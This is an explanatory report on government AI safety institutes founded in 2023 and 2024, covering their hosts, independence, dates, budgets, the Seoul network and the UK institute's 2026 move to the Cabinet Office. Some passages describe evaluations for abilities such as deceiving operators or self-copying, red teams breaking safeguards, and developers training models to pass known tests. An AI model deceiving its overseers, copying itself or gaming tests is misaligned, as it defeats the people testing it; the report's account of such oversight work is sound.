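# National AI safety institutes: which governments founded them in 2023 and 2024, and where they sit in the state

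## What is an AI safety institute, and what would make one independent?

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that mainly tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Governments began founding these institutes in November 2023. They focus mainly on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) identifies four traits shared by the earliest institutes, in the UK, the US and Japan. They belonged to the government, built their work around technical experts, worked only on safety rather than on all of AI policy, and had no regulatory powers. The term also covers bodies that do similar work under other names.

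### Why governments wanted their own testers

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and the pace of what followed surprised officials. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, called the release a "Sputnik moment" in her foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the first AI safety institute. Officials had few ways of judging the new models for themselves. According to *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024), companies normally just briefed them on the potential risks until late 2023.

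The founding paper explained why briefings were not enough. Most tests of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, and no outsider could verify the results. Developers also followed no common standard, so two companies could both report a low risk and mean different things by it. Some tests also require classified knowledge. To judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon, a tester has to know which steps are hard, and states guard that information closely. Private auditors could in principle have checked the companies' results and developed a common standard, if the companies had let them in, but they could not have supplied the classified knowledge. The need for that knowledge is therefore the strongest of these reasons for a public body. The UK government's press release for the launch, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, said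 more bluntly that developers should not be "marking their own homework".

The UK raised the question with other governments at the AI Safety Summit, which it hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, the countries present agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement on the risks of frontier AI. On the second day, ten countries, the EU and the leaders of companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft held a separate session on testing.

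The chair's statement from that session, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), records their agreement that frontier models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment. They also agreed that developers remain responsible for their own tests, but that governments have an "increasing role" in making sure outsiders test the models too. Governments planned to invest in public testing capability, share results with countries where a model would be used, and work towards common standards.

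All of this came with qualifiers such as "depending on their circumstances" and "where possible". Mohanty and Bharadwaj write that the companies at Bletchley committed to independent testing of their latest models. That overstates the chair's statement, which names no model, sets no period of access and includes no penalty. The UK launched its institute the same day, and the US had just announced its own.

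### What an institute does, and what it cannot do

Testing models is the core of the work. In a test, which specialists call an evaluation, they pick a capability that worries them, write tasks that would reveal it, run the model on those tasks and study the results. The UK's founding paper listed four areas to begin with: help for malicious actors, for instance in hacking or biology; harm to society, such as bias or manipulation; safeguards, which testers would try to break; and abilities that could let a model escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself. In spring 2026 the UK institute, now called AISI, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step cyber-attacks from start to finish.

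Such a result shows that the model can carry out the attack. A failure would have been less informative, because the model might lack the ability or the testers might not have found the right prompt or given it the right tools. The founding paper acknowledged that evaluators can underestimate a system in this way, and it ruled out any pass/fail verdict.

Araujo and colleagues sort the rest of the work into research, standards and cooperation. Research includes developing better evaluation methods and working on "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. Standards work means writing guidance for developers, such as how to protect a model from theft, and giving findings to the established standards organisations. Cooperation means exchanging methods and results with other governments, companies and academics. This is difficult because what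 testers learn about a model is often commercially sensitive and sometimes bears on national security.

Most institutes cannot license a model, fine its developer or block its release, so they can act only by sharing what they learn. The main exception is the EU's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act. techUK (2024), the trade association of the British technology industry, described the UK institute's findings as early warnings and said that developers decide whether to release their systems. Araujo and colleagues think the lack of powers has mostly helped, because it keeps institutes small, technical and out of political fights, and makes it easier to work with companies. They also report the worry that a comfortable voluntary relationship may weaken support for binding regulation, and they concede that an agency with both expertise and powers might write sounder rules.

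What an institute learns depends on its access to models. In pre-deployment testing, outsiders examine a model before its developer releases it, while the developer can still add safeguards or delay the release. Most institutes do this through a voluntary access agreement, under which a developer lets an institute test its models without being legally required to. The two sides have to agree on which version the testers see, how long they can test it, and who may read the results.

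Variengien and Martinet (2024) point out in *AI Safety Institutes* that the kind of access matters as much as the timing. Testers with black-box access can only send prompts and read the answers, while those with white-box access can also examine the model's internal workings. It also matters whether testers get the model before or after its final tuning, when developers typically train it to refuse harmful requests. Testing an untuned version can reveal abilities that don't show in the finished product.

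### Where a body can sit in the state

The host of a safety institute is the ministry, agency, university or research institute it belongs to. In many countries, bodies partly separate from ministries account for more than half of public employment and central spending, according to *Distributed Public Governance*, published by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Four forms of these bodies matter for safety institutes.

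A unit inside a ministry has no legal existence of its own. Its staff work for the minister, who can usually give it new tasks, rename it or close it without asking parliament.

An agency under a ministry has its own management, but the minister still sets the framework. Countries draw the lines differently, and the distinctions can be fine. According to the UK government's *Public bodies*, an executive agency such as the Met Office, the national weather service, is administratively distinct from its department but legally part of it. A non-departmental public body such as the British Council is not part of any department and works at arm's length from ministers.

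A publicly funded research institute, often part of a university, gets most of its money from the state but is managed by scientists. The government influences it more through grants and contracts than through orders. Its researchers may expect to publish freely, though a contract can limit that.

Finally, some bodies are created by law. The law sets their duties and often how their head is chosen, and only the legislature can change that law. This form overlaps with the others, because a law can also set up an agency or a research institute.

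The Cabinet Office's *Public Bodies Handbook* recommends choosing among the British types according to how much freedom from ministerial control a body needs to do its job. It is hard to say how much a body that tests models needs. A government has reason to keep its testers under close control if it wants quick answers about a national security threat, but it has reason to give them more freedom if it wants the public and other countries to believe those answers.

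### Formal and practical independence

Political scientists have long studied the independence of regulators, such as energy and telecoms authorities. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, define political independence as the degree to which an agency makes day-to-day decisions without politicians interfering through threats or inducements, and without weighing politicians' preferences. Formal independence is the protection that the agency's legal instruments give it. Practical independence, which the literature calls "actual" or "de facto", is how freely it acts in practice. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, add that pressure also comes from industry. An agency can resist pressure from its minister and still serve the companies it oversees, which economists call capture.

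An agency's formal independence often differs from its independence in practice. Gilardi and Maggetti compared the two in 16 European regulators and found a link too weak to distinguish from chance. Germany's financial regulator was more independent in practice than on paper, and Sweden's was less so. Hanretty and Koop studied 87 regulators in Western Europe. They could not observe interference directly, so they counted how often the chief executive changed, and how often a new one arrived within six months of a change of government. By these measures, formal independence had a modest effect on practical independence, and the strength of a country's rule of law mattered far more. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because 16 cases are too few to detect a modest effect reliably. Legal protection probably helps, but an agency's statute does not reliably show how independently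 it acts.

These findings apply to safety institutes only by analogy, because most institutes do not regulate anyone. Independence also does not guarantee good work. The UK's Financial Services Authority was independent formally and in practice and employed more than 2,500 people, but it still drew public blame for failing to prevent the financial crisis.

### Six questions to put to any institute

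Researchers score a regulator's independence on details such as the head's term of office, the rules for dismissal, the source of the budget and the movement of staff between the agency and industry. The questions below adapt that approach to bodies that test models. The type of host alone does not determine the answers. The OECD's *The governance of sector regulators*, which covers 163 regulators, found that even those inside ministries can have good safeguards. All six examples are invented.

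An institute is better protected if it has a statutory basis, which is a law that creates a body or fixes its duties, so that a minister alone cannot abolish or redefine it. Suppose a minister founds an institute by order and tells it to test every powerful model on the market. Her successor finds the reports awkward and signs a new order limiting the institute to testing the government's own chatbots. If a law had set the institute's duties, he would have needed a majority in parliament to change them. The drawback is that a law is slow to amend, and the right tests may be different next year.

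An institute's independence depends partly on who appoints and removes its head. The *RSCAS Regulatory Agencies Report 2009* surveyed 175 agencies in 88 countries and found that the typical agency's head had a fixed, renewable five-year term, and that politicians could not dismiss that person over the agency's decisions. A director whom the minister can dismiss at any time is less protected. Her team might discover that a simple trick makes a model recommend dangerous doses, just after the minister has announced its purchase for the country's hospitals. She could publish the finding and risk her post, or wait until the contract is signed. A fixed term would make publishing much easier, except perhaps in its last year, when she hopes for renewal.

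An institute's independence depends partly on who sets its budget and for how long. In the OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016), 88% of the 48 regulators surveyed had annual budgets, which can increase the risk of undue influence. For example, an institute that learns its budget every December might finish a report in October criticizing a model from the country's largest software company, whose chair advises the finance minister. Even if nobody asks for a delay, the institute's head might hold the report until January to protect the budget. Funding settled for four years would remove that reason to wait.

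An institute's independence depends partly on who decides what it publishes, and especially on who has the final say over which facts count as secret. Some secrecy is legitimate, since a developer that knows the exact test can train its model to pass. But suppose an institute's testers defeat a model's safeguards in seven out of ten attempts. Its agreement with the developer lets the company remove trade secrets from the report, and the host ministry's press office has to approve the text. If the company removes the figure and the press office softens the rest, the public reads only that the safeguards "could be stronger".

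An institute's independence depends partly on whether it has a legal right to access models or relies on developers' goodwill. Without that right, a developer could give an institute six weeks with one model, read an unflattering report, and offer four days with the next. The institute would have no remedy, and its staff would remember the episode when they wrote their next report. A legal right of access would prevent developers from applying this pressure. Still, goodwill is not always so fragile, because companies know that a government may legislate if they refuse access, as Araujo and colleagues note.

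An institute may be less independent if its host ministry also promotes the AI industry. Suppose a deputy minister is trying to persuade a developer to build a research campus in her country when she receives her institute's draft report on that developer's model. She could ask for one more round of checks, delaying the report until after the model goes on sale without suppressing any of it. Moving the institute out of her ministry would end that conflict, but without a powerful host, the institute might come to depend more on developers for access, expertise and staff. Gilardi and Maggetti suggest that pressure from politicians and pressure from industry tend to offset each other, so an agency controlled by a minister is less likely to be controlled by companies as well.

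## Which governments set one up in 2023 and 2024?

Between November 2023 and November 2024, seven jurisdictions either created a safety institute or gave the job to an existing body. Published founding dates often disagree because some writers count from a minister's promise, others from the naming of a director, and others from the first day of work. The table lists the announcement and the start of work separately, with the seven roughly in the order they started.

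| Jurisdiction | Announced | Operating | Original host | Initial money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 26 October 2023 | 2 November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) | £100 million, for the taskforce that became the institute |
| US | 1 November 2023 | Early 2024 (leaders named on 7 February) | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce | Up to $10 million |
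| Japan | 21 December 2023 | 14 February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) | Unclear |
| EU (AI Office) | Early 2024 | May 2024 | European Commission, in its technology department, DG Connect | €46.5 million, from existing budgets |
| Singapore | May 2024 | May 2024, in a centre dating from 2022 | Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million, for the centre in 2022 |
| Canada | April 2024 | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a ministry | C$50 million |
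| South Korea | May 2024 | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) | Tentatively 10 to 20 billion won a year |

### How firm are the dates?

The British dates are the most certain. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak promised the institute on 26 October 2023, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), and the government launched it a week later, on the last day of the Bletchley summit. The government could move that fast because it already had a team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, which ministers had announced in April. The taskforce became the institute, with Ian Hogarth still as chair and the taskforce's researchers as the first staff. According to the UK government's founding paper, the taskforce's other work, such as finding uses for AI in public services, stayed with DSIT's policy teams.

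The United States announced its institute on 1 November 2023. In *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), the U.S. Department of Commerce said only that it "will establish" the institute through NIST. The press release is undated, but NIST (2023) wrote on 2 November that the news had come "yesterday".

The US institute has no clear opening date. In *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, the U.S. Department of Commerce named Elizabeth Kelly as director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer, but the release says both that the institute "will be established" at NIST and that it "was established" there. A briefing by Japan's Cabinet Office, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の今後の活動について* ("On the future activities of the AI Safety Institute", 2024), dates the appointments to 7 February 2024. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *The AI Safety Institute International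 Network* (2024), says only that the institute became operational in early 2024, which is probably as precise as the record allows.

Japan's institute opened later than planned. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced it on 21 December 2023, according to Japan's Cabinet Office (2024), and Digital Watch reported in *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024* that he wanted it to start the next month. The economy ministry, METI, gives the launch date as 14 February in *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024). Secondary sources are less reliable on launch dates. In *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, the European think tank CFG lists 2 February for the US and 4 February for Japan, but the official pages give 7 and 14 February.

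The EU and Singapore institutes are harder to date because both governments built on something older. For the EU's AI Office, Araujo and colleagues give early 2024 and CFG gives 24 May; the table treats early 2024 as the announcement and 24 May as the start of work. Singapore designated its Digital Trust Centre as the country's safety institute in May 2024. CFG lists the centre under 1 June 2022, but using that as the institute's founding date would place Singapore ahead of the UK.

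Canada and South Korea each opened an institute in November 2024, about half a year after announcing plans for it. The Canadian government promised the money on 7 April, and South Korea announced its plan in May at the summit it hosted. Anyone listing institutes that summer or autumn therefore had to decide whether to include planned ones.

### What the first money paid for

The sums in the table are not directly comparable. Summaries misstate the British figure most often. CFG and Araujo and colleagues both give it as £100 million until 2030, but Araujo and colleagues took their figures from CFG, so the two are not independent sources. In the founding paper, the UK government described the £100 million as the initial investment in the taskforce. It separately promised to repeat the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, if the institute could show it still needed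 that much. CSIS, relying on its own contacts, put the budget at about £50 million a year, a rate at which £100 million would last two years.

Not all of the £100 million was originally meant for safety. In April 2023 the UK government, in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, asked the taskforce to speed up the development of Britain's own capability in foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. By October, Sunak was calling the whole sum "more funding for AI safety than any other country in the world". His total included money meant for building capability, though the UK would probably have led on a stricter count too.

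The US center received its first dedicated money after four months. Senate Democrats, in *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*, reported "up to $10 million" in the spending bill for fiscal year 2024. On 7 March, Senator Todd Young's office put the amount at $10 million in *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). Young, a Republican, had lobbied for it with another Republican and two Democrats. The Biden administration then asked for another $47.7 million for 2025 to cover the institute and related work on AI research, standards and testing.

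The figures for other institutes are even less useful for estimating what they could spend on testing. The EU's €46.5 million was for setting up an office that also enforces a law. Singapore's S$50 million went to the Digital Trust Centre two years before the centre became a safety institute, and CFG could not tell how much remained. CFG spreads Canada's C$50 million over five years, which would come to C$10 million a year, a fraction of the British budget. CSIS, however, found no stated period for the Canadian money.

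### What the Seoul Statement committed its signatories to

By May 2024 so many governments had or wanted an institute that they discussed forming a network at the AI Seoul Summit, the successor to the Bletchley summit. On 21 May the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a short annex to the summit's main declaration, which the UK government published as *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The ten countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

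The document committed its signatories to very little. They commended the creation or expansion of "public and/or government-backed institutions, including AI Safety Institutes", but none promised to found one. They declared an intention to coordinate their work and make their testing methods compatible, which "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring incidents, exchanging evaluations and setting up shared technical resources. The document mentions a network only at the end, as a "shared ambition" to develop one "among key partners". The signatories set no date or budget and did not say who the key partners were.

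The British government described the agreement as more binding than a statement of intent is. In its announcement of the same day, which the British telecoms innovation network UKTIN reposted, it said that the agreement "has committed nations to work together to launch" the network.

The vague wording of the main Seoul Declaration made it easy to sign. Governments backed "AI safety institutes, research programmes and/or other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies". A government could agree to that whether its testers sat in a ministry, a laboratory or a regulator, or if it had no testers yet.

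### Why Germany and Italy signed but did not join

In September 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced who would attend the network's first meeting. The list included nine of the eleven Seoul signatories, all except Germany and Italy, plus Kenya, which had not signed.

CSIS reports the change without giving a reason, and signing had never guaranteed membership. There are two possible explanations, but neither is sufficient alone. The European Commission could represent Germany and Italy, but it could also have represented France, which joined. CFG noted that year that Germany and Italy had announced no detailed plans for an institute, but Australia and Kenya, which also joined, had no institute either.

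Together, the two explanations fit every case. An EU country that the Commission already represented had little need to be a member itself unless it also had its own testers. France had them in a sense, since two of its public research bodies had announced a joint programme to evaluate AI models in May 2024. Australia and Kenya had nobody else to represent them. This is an inference from the pattern of membership, and the actual reason may have been more mundane. Germany had also sounded lukewarm from the start. When the UK launched its institute, Japan and Canada welcomed it, while the German government told the UK government that it was "interestedly taking notice".

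### The ten founding members

The network began work on 21 November 2024 in San Francisco. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. (Some accounts date the network to May, because Raimondo had announced it in Seoul.)

The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes the members as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices that facilitate AI safety and evaluation". Under this definition, a government without an institute could join if it had only an office with some official mandate in the field. The statement sets no minimum for staff, budget or testing ability.

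Six of the ten founders had opened an institute by the end of that month: the UK, the US, Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea. The Commission took part through the AI Office, and France through its evaluation work. Shortly before the meeting, CSIS observed that Australia and Kenya had not yet said whether they would set up an institute. CSIS suggested that the network might ask future applicants to show a minimum of expertise. Such a test could have excluded some of the founders.

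### Why the counts differ

Sources differ on how many safety institutes existed in 2024. Araujo and colleagues put three in their "first wave". The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, counted four by adding Singapore, and mentioned the EU office's safety unit separately. CFG profiled six, adding the EU and France but leaving out Canada and South Korea for lack of detail. The network had ten members, and eleven parties had signed in Seoul.

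Araujo and colleagues found seven jurisdictions with bodies similar to a safety institute: the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. The table above also lists seven, but it includes South Korea, which opened an institute in 2024, and omits France, which did not create a national one until January 2025.

Most of the disagreement is over whether to count planned institutes and bodies with other duties, but some is over government backing. Some analysts treat the Chinese AI Safety Network, a grouping of Chinese organisations, as an equivalent. Araujo and colleagues left it out because the government seemed to have little to do with it. They also noted that it had no website in Chinese, and they could not tell whether its members would have done the listed projects without it.

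### Does the "first wave" hold together?

Araujo and colleagues argued that the British, American and Japanese institutes form a distinct type, shaped by the process that led to the Bletchley summit and centred on testing advanced models. They set the other four apart for different reasons. The EU's AI Office regulates a whole market. Singapore had repurposed an existing body, and too little was known about the result. Canada's looked similar but had published nothing. France put innovation alongside safety, an approach they thought might start a second wave that would appeal more to developing countries.

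The distinction between the three and the EU is the easiest to defend because anyone can check a body's legal powers. CFG went further and argued that the AI Office is not a safety institute, because the Commission gave it that role only after the network was under way. CFG also noted that the office still had no head for its safety unit more than 104 days after its launch, whereas the US institute had hired Paul Christiano as head of AI safety within 74 days. Slow hiring is a fair criticism, but it doesn't make the office a different kind of body. CSIS expected the safety unit to do most of what an institute does, with about 50 staff, compared with 20 to 30 at the established institutes. The AI Office as a whole is not a safety institute, since testing is not its main job, but its safety unit comes close.

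The distinction is much weaker for Canada and Singapore, where it rested on missing information. Canada opened its institute the month after the paper came out. Singapore was arguably ahead of Japan by then. It had released Project Moonshot, a toolkit for testing language models, and CFG credited it with red-teaming a frontier model (attacking it to find weaknesses). CSIS named Singapore with the US and the UK among the more mature members. Singapore also had a direct link to Bletchley, because it agreed to build tests for frontier models with the UK's institute on the day that institute launched. The clearest remaining difference is that Singapore's institute sat in a university.

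Japan's institute is the hardest of the three to fit into the type because it lacked a focus on frontier AI from the start. In March 2024, Japan's Cabinet Office compared the three institutes. It said the American one would deal with AI that seriously threatened national security, the economy or public health and safety, and the British one would look at models that could serve both peaceful and harmful ends, including cyber-attacks. It provisionally described the scope of Japan's institute as "not limited" to generative AI or large general-purpose models.

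The methods also differed. According to the same comparison, the UK institute would test companies' models itself, while NIST would write guidelines and tools for developers. Japan's institute would study standards and testing methods. The provisional duties METI published at the launch do not include testing any particular model. A year later the Japan AI Safety Institute, in its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025), defined AI safety to include fairness, privacy and transparency, and gave driving innovation as part of its purpose. Araujo and colleagues had set France apart because of a similar mix of aims.

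Japan's government wrote that it was founding its institute "like" the American and British ones, and all three were technical bodies inside the state with no power to regulate. "First wave" works well as a name for the first governments to take up the Bletchley idea, but it is a poor guide to what their institutes did. According to the Japanese comparison, only one of the three set out to test companies' models itself.

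## Why has the UK institute moved from a ministry to the centre of government?

The UK institute moved because the government abolished its ministry. On 22 July 2026 Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, announced the break-up of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had housed the institute since 2023. The institute went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments. The announcement gave no reason specific to the institute, but Burnham was bringing AI policy closer to his office, and the institute had been close to that office from the start.

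### From taskforce to directorate

The New York Times traced the institute to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In its report, which The Indian Express carried in May 2026, Sunak recalled that the pace of development "was surprising even to them". Ministers put £100 million into the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023, and it became the institute on 2 November that year.

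The taskforce had spent four months building a team that could test frontier models, and the institute kept the taskforce's advisory board. The UK government promised the institute priority access to a £300 million network of public supercomputers. The institute's first job was to prepare for the powerful models that developers expected to release in 2024. Ministers also expected it to supply regulators with tools, such as ones for checking training data for bias.

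The institute was formally a directorate of DSIT, so the technology secretary was in charge of it, but it dealt with foreign bodies under its own name. By February 2024 it had taken on 23 researchers. That month it announced a partnership with the French research institute Inria, and in April it agreed with the US center to run joint tests, share access to models and exchange staff.

### What changed with the name in 2025

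Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. In the accompanying press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, DSIT said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which it would run with the Home Office, the interior ministry. One of the team's first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. DSIT also promised that the institute would work more closely with the defence ministry's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

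Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The 2023 launch announcement does not entirely support Hogarth. It listed bias among the risks to explore, so the remit shrank on paper.

In practice the change was probably smaller. The institute kept studying how AI can manipulate people, and in 2025 it published research showing that chatbots can shift political opinions. It did not drop the more speculative risks either. In a letter to Parliament about the renamed institute, Kyle wrote that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

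Kyle redefined the institute, a national testing body, in a speech and then informed both Houses of Parliament by letter. He needed no vote because no law had set the institute's duties.

The same press release announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. Another DSIT team, the Sovereign AI unit, would work with the company on using AI in public services and for economic growth. DSIT was therefore seeking a partnership with a developer while testing its products. There is no sign that this made the tests less strict, and by May 2026 the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had examined, including Anthropic's Claude.

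### How a government unit hired specialists

A ministry cannot match the salaries at AI companies. Institute staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down or left pay packages worth millions of dollars. Some call the job a government "tour of duty". About 100 people worked there in May 2026, drawn from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies.

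The outside chair, Hogarth, helped make the institute feel unlike a ministry. He is a technology investor and was an early backer of Anthropic. He sold his stake after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest, when the company was worth a small fraction of what it is now. The sale removed the most obvious financial conflict at the top, but the institute recruits from a small industry, so other conflicts will keep arising.

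The institute also needed some flexibility in the hiring rules. Civil servants must normally be hired through open competition, but the Civil Service Commission, which enforces the rule, can allow exceptions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite the lower pay. They cite the commission's account of urgent and specialist recruitment for a government priority.

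The specialists offer developers free and fairly ruthless testing. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, told the New York Times that his group had broken the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The team gives such results to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. This exchange is the main reason a company might want to cooperate without a legal duty to do so. But the institute's researchers do not learn how developers train their leading models.

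The senior posts have been less stable than the staff numbers. Adam Beaumont, formerly a top AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in May 2026. Henry de Zoete was director by September, and by late November he shared the post with Nate Burnikell.

Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, first under Keir Starmer and then under Burnham. She gave up both jobs at the end of September for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her two roles show that the institute had direct access to Downing Street while it still belonged to DSIT. They also meant that someone who ran the tests was helping to make the policy that the tests informed.

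### What the budget figures cover

Published figures for the institute's funding include £66 million, £240 million and £360 million. They differ at least partly because they cover different periods. The £66 million is an annual budget, while the two larger sums make sense only as totals for several years. At £66 million a year, £240 million would last just over three and a half years, and £360 million about five and a half.

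In May 2026, the New York Times cited the £360 million without saying what period it covered, and compared it with the roughly $10 million that the US center would receive "this year". The £360 million is a total for several years. At the paper's exchange rate, the British institute receives nearly nine times as much per year as the American one, far less than the 48 to 1 ratio between the article's two figures.

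Salaries can make up only a modest part of the budget. A hundred people at the £145,000 ceiling would cost £14.5 million a year, before pensions and the pay of senior leaders. Much of the rest presumably goes on computing power and grants to outside researchers.

The institute may receive more money. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reported that the 2026 Budget had added £500 million for "testing frontier AI", for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It gave no breakdown, so it is unclear how much of this, if any, would go to the institute.

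### The move of July 2026

Burnham's government split DSIT's functions among three departments, according to the Cabinet Office's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Science and innovation went to the business department, which became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST). Online safety, telecoms and the government's digital service went to the culture department. AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the institute went to the Cabinet Office.

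The stated reason was that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy" and belong in the departments where they can have the most effect. For the work that went to the Cabinet Office, the fact sheet cited the urgency of getting the civil service to adopt AI. That explains why the adoption teams moved, but not why a body that looks for dangerous capabilities should be placed with them.

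Critics objected more to the abolition of DSIT than to the institute's move. As Raconteur reported, Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, called the decision "a big mistake" that would waste time. The Institute for Government, a think tank, has estimated that a new department costs at least £15 million at the outset and far more in lost productivity. It also found that later governments tended to undo very large departments, because big sectors of the economy crowded out small ones.

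The think tank's point about crowding out applies to DBIST but hardly to the institute, which was not part of the merger. Hogarth's warning is more relevant, since the institute's staff could earn far more elsewhere and have little reason to sit through a reorganisation. No exodus is visible so far. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) still counted more than a hundred technical experts there in October. This is weak evidence, because three months is a short time and a headcount does not show who has left.

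Downing Street and the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, justified moving DSIT's work into other departments on grounds that had little to do with AI testing. Downing Street said the move would make technology an engine of growth, and Reynolds argued that it brought technology closer to industrial policy.

A better argument for the move is that the institute's findings concern many departments. A model that can hack a bank matters to the Treasury and the security services as much as to a technology ministry, and coordinating departments is the Cabinet Office's job. The technology ministry and the Cabinet Office were already sharing this work before the move. In April 2026, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, cited the institute's tests in *AI cyber threats*, a warning to business leaders about AI-assisted hacking (Kendall and Jarvis,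 2026).

### Who is responsible for the institute now?

The institute's website is out of date. At the end of November 2026, four months after Burnham announced the end of DSIT, it still described the institute as a research organisation within that department. Official evidence consistently indicates that the institute is now in the Cabinet Office. The fact sheet lists it there, the Cabinet Office announced Leung's appointment, and a Cabinet Office spokesperson answered press questions about the institute in September.

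Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, oversees the institute. He attends cabinet and holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and DBIST. The institute's directors therefore report through the Cabinet Office to Narayan, who reports to the prime minister.

The new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet (OPMC) combines 10 Downing Street with the core Cabinet Office functions that serve the prime minister and cabinet. The fact sheet places a new AI Taskforce in the OPMC to drive overall strategy, but it places the institute only in the Cabinet Office. It is safest to describe the institute as part of the Cabinet Office, working alongside the OPMC. Leung links the institute to the new taskforce, which she also serves as security adviser. The AI Taskforce of 2026 is a strategy team and is separate from the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023.

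The institute must still answer to Parliament while under ministers' control, but its record there is mixed. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, complained to de Zoete on 7 September that a meeting request made in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute had then proposed a date in the parliamentary recess. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," Byrne wrote. The reorganisation may have contributed to the delay, though Byrne did not mention it.

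### How Britain lost early access and regained it

In April 2026 the voluntary system was working well for Britain. Anthropic was keeping its new Mythos model from the public because of the model's hacking ability, but it gave the institute access, which no other government body outside the US received. The institute released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. In June, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had seen both Mythos and a related model, Fable, before release.

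On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only, which did not include the institute. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. De Zoete confirmed in a letter to Byrne that the institute had been left out, and wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had the model. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

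On 9 September, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about the matter in the House of Commons. In the reply quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and did not mention the missing model.

The White House's role in the move is less certain. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had reviewed them. Politico's sources were two unnamed people, a senior US official and someone familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The official said the US wanted to secure its own systems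 before partners saw the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model".

A British official, also unnamed, then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story ran in Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In public, the British government said only that the institute continued to work closely with the US government and the companies.

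The White House's request probably explains why the institute did not get Mythos 5.1, but nobody has proved it. *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, Enikos' Greek account of the Politico story, reports that Anthropic wrote at the launch that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad, which fits this explanation. GPT-6 Astra is harder to explain, since the institute tested it at about the same time. American testers may have finished with Astra first. If so, the White House was asking for them to go first and had not banned British testing outright.

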